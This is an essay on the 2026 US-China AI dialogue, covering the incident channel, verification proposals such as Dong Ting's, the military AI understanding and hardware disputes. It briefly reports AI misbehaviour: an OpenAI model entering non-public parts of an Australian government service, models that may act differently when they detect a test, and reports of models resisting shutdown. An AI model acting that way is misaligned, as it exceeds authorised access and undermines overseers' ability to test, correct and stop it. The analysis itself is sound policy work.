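The US and China held the first session of their new AI dialogue in September as part of their eighth round of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit and said at the White House that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interprets as opposition to new guardrails.

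Each government then published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
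| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Verification, inspection or chips | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use it. But the Chinese text still used "AI", as did *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the state news agency Xinhua. Either China had not agreed to the new name or it did not feel bound to use it at home.

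The two names could lead to a disagreement about what the incident channel covers. Taken literally, an "SI incident" would involve only the most advanced systems, whereas an "AI incident" might include a faked video that causes a panic. However, the two governments may be using different names for the same thing. That would be easier to fix than the problem Guo and Zhang found, in which the United States and China used the same words to mean different things.

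The silence on verification is less revealing than it looks, because neither passage contains a commitment to limit AI development that inspectors could check.

### An incident channel without a threshold

In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. The September texts do not specify whether the United States would have to tell China about a case like this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert.

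Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A paper from Tsinghua University's CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, raises the same concern about cyber incidents. The risk of such mistakes is the best argument for the channel, because a government that has just detected a rival's AI agent in its network needs to know quickly whether anyone sent it.

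Several American proposals would model the channel on naval agreements. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, cite the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as evidence that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some value in attending. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before an emergency.

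The most detailed Chinese proposal appeared in early October in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"), published by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account that publishes commentary for Chinese state media. The piece cited someone involved in the negotiations. It proposed that the two sides agree on which incidents they must report, how soon, what information they must share, and rules for a government that fails to report.

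The last of these would lead towards verification, because a government can accuse its rival of hiding an incident only if it can learn about the incident independently. Spies and cyber defenders may sometimes detect incidents, but one inside a closed laboratory might leave no trace outsiders could find.

### Shenzhen and the November session

The two sides prepared different agendas for November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Yuyuan Tantian expected officials to work on grading risks, reporting incidents and giving more countries a say. The agendas overlap on incidents and could also overlap on testing, since officials cannot decide which models are dangerous until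 they agree how to measure danger.

It is unclear whether officials held the session as planned. Gilad Abiri still described it as due that month in an article in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, after the Shenzhen summit. Abiri argued that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

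On 16 November, three days before the summit between Trump and Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese companies' access to American AI chips abroad. The same day, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. She replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should form exclusive blocs around it, China News Service reported.

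At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that it had harmful elements. Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against AI risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Trump's objection to global rules leaves room for a bilateral arrangement, and he had accepted one in September. But in Washington he had been reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead, and a limit on training would be a guardrail of that kind.

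Bessent announced the main result on American television the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent's wording varied between "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The first would cover an air-defence system that makes many decisions a minute when firing at incoming missiles, but the second might not.

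The agreement, if China confirms it, extends the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to other military force. It would also be very hard to verify, because satellites cannot show whether an officer considered a target or merely approved a computer's recommendation. An article in China-US Focus had already warned, after the Geneva talks, that parallel statements by the two governments would be hard to verify and enforce.

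In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with this competition. He also said that the leaders had not discussed the spying allegations surrounding Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both governments seem to have kept their disputes about chips and spying separate from the small area where they could agree.

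### Dong Ting's case for verification before trust

The clearest Chinese argument for verification came from Dong Ting, an associate professor and fellow at CISS. Dong (2026) begins *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* by criticizing the release of Mythos, a powerful model that the American company Anthropic introduced in April and at first made available only to selected institutions. According to Dong, the model was classified as potentially catastrophic mostly by standards that American institutions had written for American products, and outsiders could not tell whether the developer had assessed the model alone. Some institutions received full access and others none, and Dong thinks the division followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records.

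She concludes that much of the American safety vocabulary, from "frontier threshold" to "safety case", also serves as industrial policy by protecting certain companies and giving export controls "a respectable name". Yet she accepts that advanced models pose real dangers in cyber, biological and chemical security. Because the same words both describe a real risk and justify shutting out a competitor, a listener can't easily tell which purpose a speaker has in mind.

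Each side has a reason to distrust the other, and each side's position hardens the other's. Chinese officials cannot separate an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. Chinese safety pledges, however sincere, do little to reassure American officials because nobody outside China can check them.

Dong argues that cooperation should come before trust, contrary to the usual advice, because Cold War rivals monitored each other without waiting for trust. She proposes that independent testers examine each AI model before release for its ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge and deceive people. After release, systems would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Modern cryptography could let outsiders verify these facts without seeing the model or its data. Scientists in China,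 the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere would jointly decide what to test and what evidence to require.

Dong expects that governments would still argue over where to draw red lines and who supplies the test data. Arms control is a limited guide, because models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. Verification would therefore have to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

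Dong's complaint about industrial policy is fair, but it applies to China too. Chinese security officials recommend "autonomous and controllable" technology, which protects Chinese chipmakers. Paul Triolo points out in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, China's most capable evaluator of advanced models, is also a developer with government support. An American company would have the same doubts about the laboratory's tests as Dong has about Anthropic's.

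The history she relies on is also less encouraging than she suggests. The superpowers monitored each other without trust, but Soviet leaders admitted inspectors to missile factories only after they had changed their minds about how much inspection would harm them.

### Who else supports verification, and how close they are to power

Dong's argument is not government policy, but she teaches at a state university and published in English, so Chinese officials may well tolerate it and may also find it useful abroad. Others hold similar views. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference, reports in the same collection that several Chinese participants told him privately, without prompting, that they supported an international standard for safety tests along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

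The Brookings Institution, a nongovernmental think tank in Washington, favors nearly the opposite order. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes starting with narrow technical problems and leaving red lines and limits on model releases until gradual confidence-building has restored some trust. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, has suggested starting with exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

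The two positions overlap on sharing test methods, which Brookings would consider confidence-building and Dong would consider the first part of a verification system. They would differ on the next step, since Dong wants independent checks even while governments still distrust each other.

Some American arguments for the talks could make verification harder. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former US officials value the dialogue for the insight it offers into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible way to persuade a sceptical Congress, but Chinese officials can also read it in the South China Morning Post, and it could lead them to suspect inspectors of spying, as Khrushchev did. Chinese state media were already suspicious of the talks. Asia Times (2026) found commentators who said Washington had sought them because it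 feared losing the AI race, and who expected tighter controls to follow.

An unofficial group of American and Chinese delegates that met in October 2025 reached more agreement. They concluded that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone", according to the text published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). Delegates to unofficial meetings can agree on such statements partly because they don't have to carry them out. Bessent later chose the same committee as the audience for his November speech.

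### Is loss of control becoming a shared threat?

A warning that humans might lose control of AI concerns everyone, so it would be a macrosecuritization if it succeeded. In September 2026 the loudest warnings came from the AI industry. After the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for stricter regulation. Amodei argued that this would require cooperation with China, but also said that China must not become the dominant AI power.

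Both governments at first treated the warnings as a rival's trick. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump dismissed fears for human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States. Amodei had made this reaction more likely by warning about both AI and China, since a Chinese reader could reasonably wonder which of the two he wanted to restrain.

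Xi's language is milder than the industry's. He describes something that could go wrong and asks for rules, monitoring and emergency plans, which fits what Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the grammar of risk. Some Chinese scientists have gone much further. Yi Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao has called for attention to "existential risks". Both help lead China's AI safety institute. Their positions give them access to officials but no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

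The two observers in Shanghai disagreed about how far such ideas had spread. Graylin found that regulators still mostly used "safety" to mean control of information, and that companies mostly did not prioritize loss of control. He expected proposals based on that risk to win little support and thought cooperation against criminals and terrorists would do better. Triolo saw a major change in thinking since 2025 and called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking.

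Graylin and Triolo relied on different people, which may explain some of the difference between their accounts. Graylin reported what companies and contacts close to the regulators had told him, while Triolo concentrated on the institutes that test models and study their risks. A September document from TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, supports Triolo. TC260 wrote that AI was showing signs of "recursive self-improvement" and that its speed and direction might exceed human control. It also covered reports of models resisting shutdown. But it asked only for "attention and vigilance" and did not call for foreign inspectors.

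More people would have to be persuaded to accept a verification agreement than a hotline. In Washington they would include the president, and Congress if the agreement were a treaty or needed funding. In Beijing they would include the party leadership and the security agencies that would have to let foreign equipment into data centres. Xi evidently accepts that losing control of AI is possible, but nothing suggests that the Ministry of State Security, which warned in 2025 about update channels in foreign hardware, accepts foreign monitoring as the remedy. Trump has publicly rejected both the danger and global rules to deal with it.

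There are several securitizing moves but not yet a macrosecuritization. Officials can now justify telling a rival about a failure in one of their own country's leading models, which is new, but they gained this ability without declaring an emergency. Bessent presented the channel as sensible management of shared risks, and the first session took place during tariff talks. This is closer to desecuritization, which may be why Trump could agree to the channel while calling the larger fear a conspiracy.

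### Should the talks leave hardware out?

Brookings recommends keeping any discussion of export controls separate from the safety talks. Past meetings give this advice some support. China raised chip controls at Geneva and the meeting achieved little, whereas the understandings reached at Lima and Washington concerned other matters. However, four or five meetings are too few to show that leaving chips out helped, and the later meetings may have achieved more because presidents attended.

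Shenzhen is a better test, because the American restrictions were three days old when the leaders met. According to Bessent, they still reached an understanding on military AI, so a dispute over hardware evidently need not prevent agreement on other issues.

The agreements that omit hardware have required very little. A government can join a dialogue, promise to report incidents and keep officers in charge of its weapons without changing what its companies build. A limit on training would restrict what they build, and verifying it would require someone to know how many chips there were and where. Dong's cryptographic records could show that a declared model ran as its owner claimed, but not that the owner had no other model running in another building.

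Chinese participants also raise the issue of hardware themselves. Graylin heard in Shanghai that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main grievance. The most common request was that Washington remove Chinese companies from its blacklists. Several people also argued that a laboratory short of chips will cut corners on safety testing. That argument is self-serving but plausible, since testing a large model thoroughly takes a lot of computing.

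Graylin proposes that the United States conditionally remove a few non-sensitive companies from its lists as a trial, alongside a shared vocabulary for incidents and safety tests that both countries recognise. Sceptics reply that the United States would give up real capability in return for goodwill. Their objection would be weaker if China accepted a specific check in exchange. Shavit similarly suggested in 2023 that verified uses of chips might lead to looser controls.

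Such a bargain would make hardware an incentive for China to accept verification, though so far hardware has mostly caused suspicion. It would also let either side withhold cooperation on safety to win concessions on trade. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still unsettled.
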